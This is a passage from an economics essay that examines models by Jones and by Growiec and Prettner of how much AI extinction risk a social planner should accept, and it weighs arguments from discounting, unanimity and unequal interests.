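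If a year of life is instead worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's model, the same growth rates, discount rate and risk aversion give a limit on acceptable risk of about 16%, more than 50 times the 0.28% under the original assumptions. Aversion to a shared fate has a smaller effect in this comparison, since an exponent of 0.5 on total welfare halves the limits, to 8% and 0.14%.

Growiec and Prettner discuss whether a planner should treat extinction like individual death. They suggest that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own lives, because people can offset individual deaths by having children. Evolution would then have favored a stronger aversion to shared risks than to separate risks of the same size. This might explain why people feel differently about the two kinds of risk, but it doesn't show that a planner should treat them differently.

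They propose raising the discount rate to account for any such extra aversion, and they test several rates. But in their results, a higher discount rate can make the planner less cautious. Under the main assumptions, raising the rate from 1% to 3% increases the acceptable chance of immediate extinction from 0.22% to 0.28%. If extinction is certain eventually, the earliest the planner would accept it falls from 613 years after the takeover to 196 years. Discounting reduces the importance of everything that happens later, including the loss of all later life, so it can't represent a special concern about losing everyone.

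Growiec and Prettner also estimate what people should pay for safety if nobody can stop AI development. Even with logarithmic utility, which makes growth more attractive and extinction more tolerable, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They get this result by treating extinction as an ordinary loss of expected utility. They conclude that current spending on safety is far too low.

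### Respecting what people would choose for themselves

Modellers can defend neutrality by arguing that the extra caution may serve no one's interests. In Jones's first model with logarithmic utility, using AI for 40 years is as good for each person as a certain doubling of their consumption, despite the one-in-three chance of death. Stopping after ten years, as the planner with an exponent of 0.7 would, is only as good as a certain 40% rise. If everyone has these preferences and cares only about their own life, the planner makes everyone worse off by their own standards to avoid a pattern of deaths that none of them minds.

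Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument against unanimity doesn't apply to a gamble that everyone shares, because it isn't certain that anyone will lose. The defence of neutrality is therefore strongest for collective death, the outcome that makes people doubt neutrality.

The argument from unanimous agreement also justifies more than most modellers would want. Suppose one launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone, and another is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen by lottery. Before the lottery is drawn, each person's life expectancy is 42 years in both cases. If unanimous agreement to raise life expectancy justifies the first launch, it also justifies the second, unless there is something wrong with the killing besides its effects. Fleurbaey's planner can follow people's wishes about the shared gamble and still refuse the killing, but someone who accepts ex ante Pareto in full can't.

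Another difficulty is that people's interests in AI differ. Jones observes that the poor would accept more risk than the rich, because extra consumption is worth more to them. If *γ* is 2 and the other figures stay the same, someone with half the average consumption would want society to use AI for about 11 years, at an 11% risk of extinction. Someone who consumes 60% more than the average wouldn't want society to use it at all. No rule can satisfy both, and the neutral planner overrules one of them by weighing their gains and losses.

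People also disagree about the danger. Growiec and Prettner list expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ranging from below 0.01% to above 95%. One person might support a launch because they think it is almost harmless, and another because they think it is the only escape from a fatal disease. The planner learns less from their agreement than if they accepted the same probabilities, because at least one of them is badly mistaken about what they are agreeing to.

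Most of the people at risk may have no say in whether the most powerful AI systems are deployed. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide, and suspect that these people are unusually willing to take existential risks. A neutral planner would not use their willingness to gamble to justify risking anyone else's life. To defend a launch by appealing to neutrality, the decision-makers would need to show that other people also stand to gain, given those people's own prospects and attitudes to risk.
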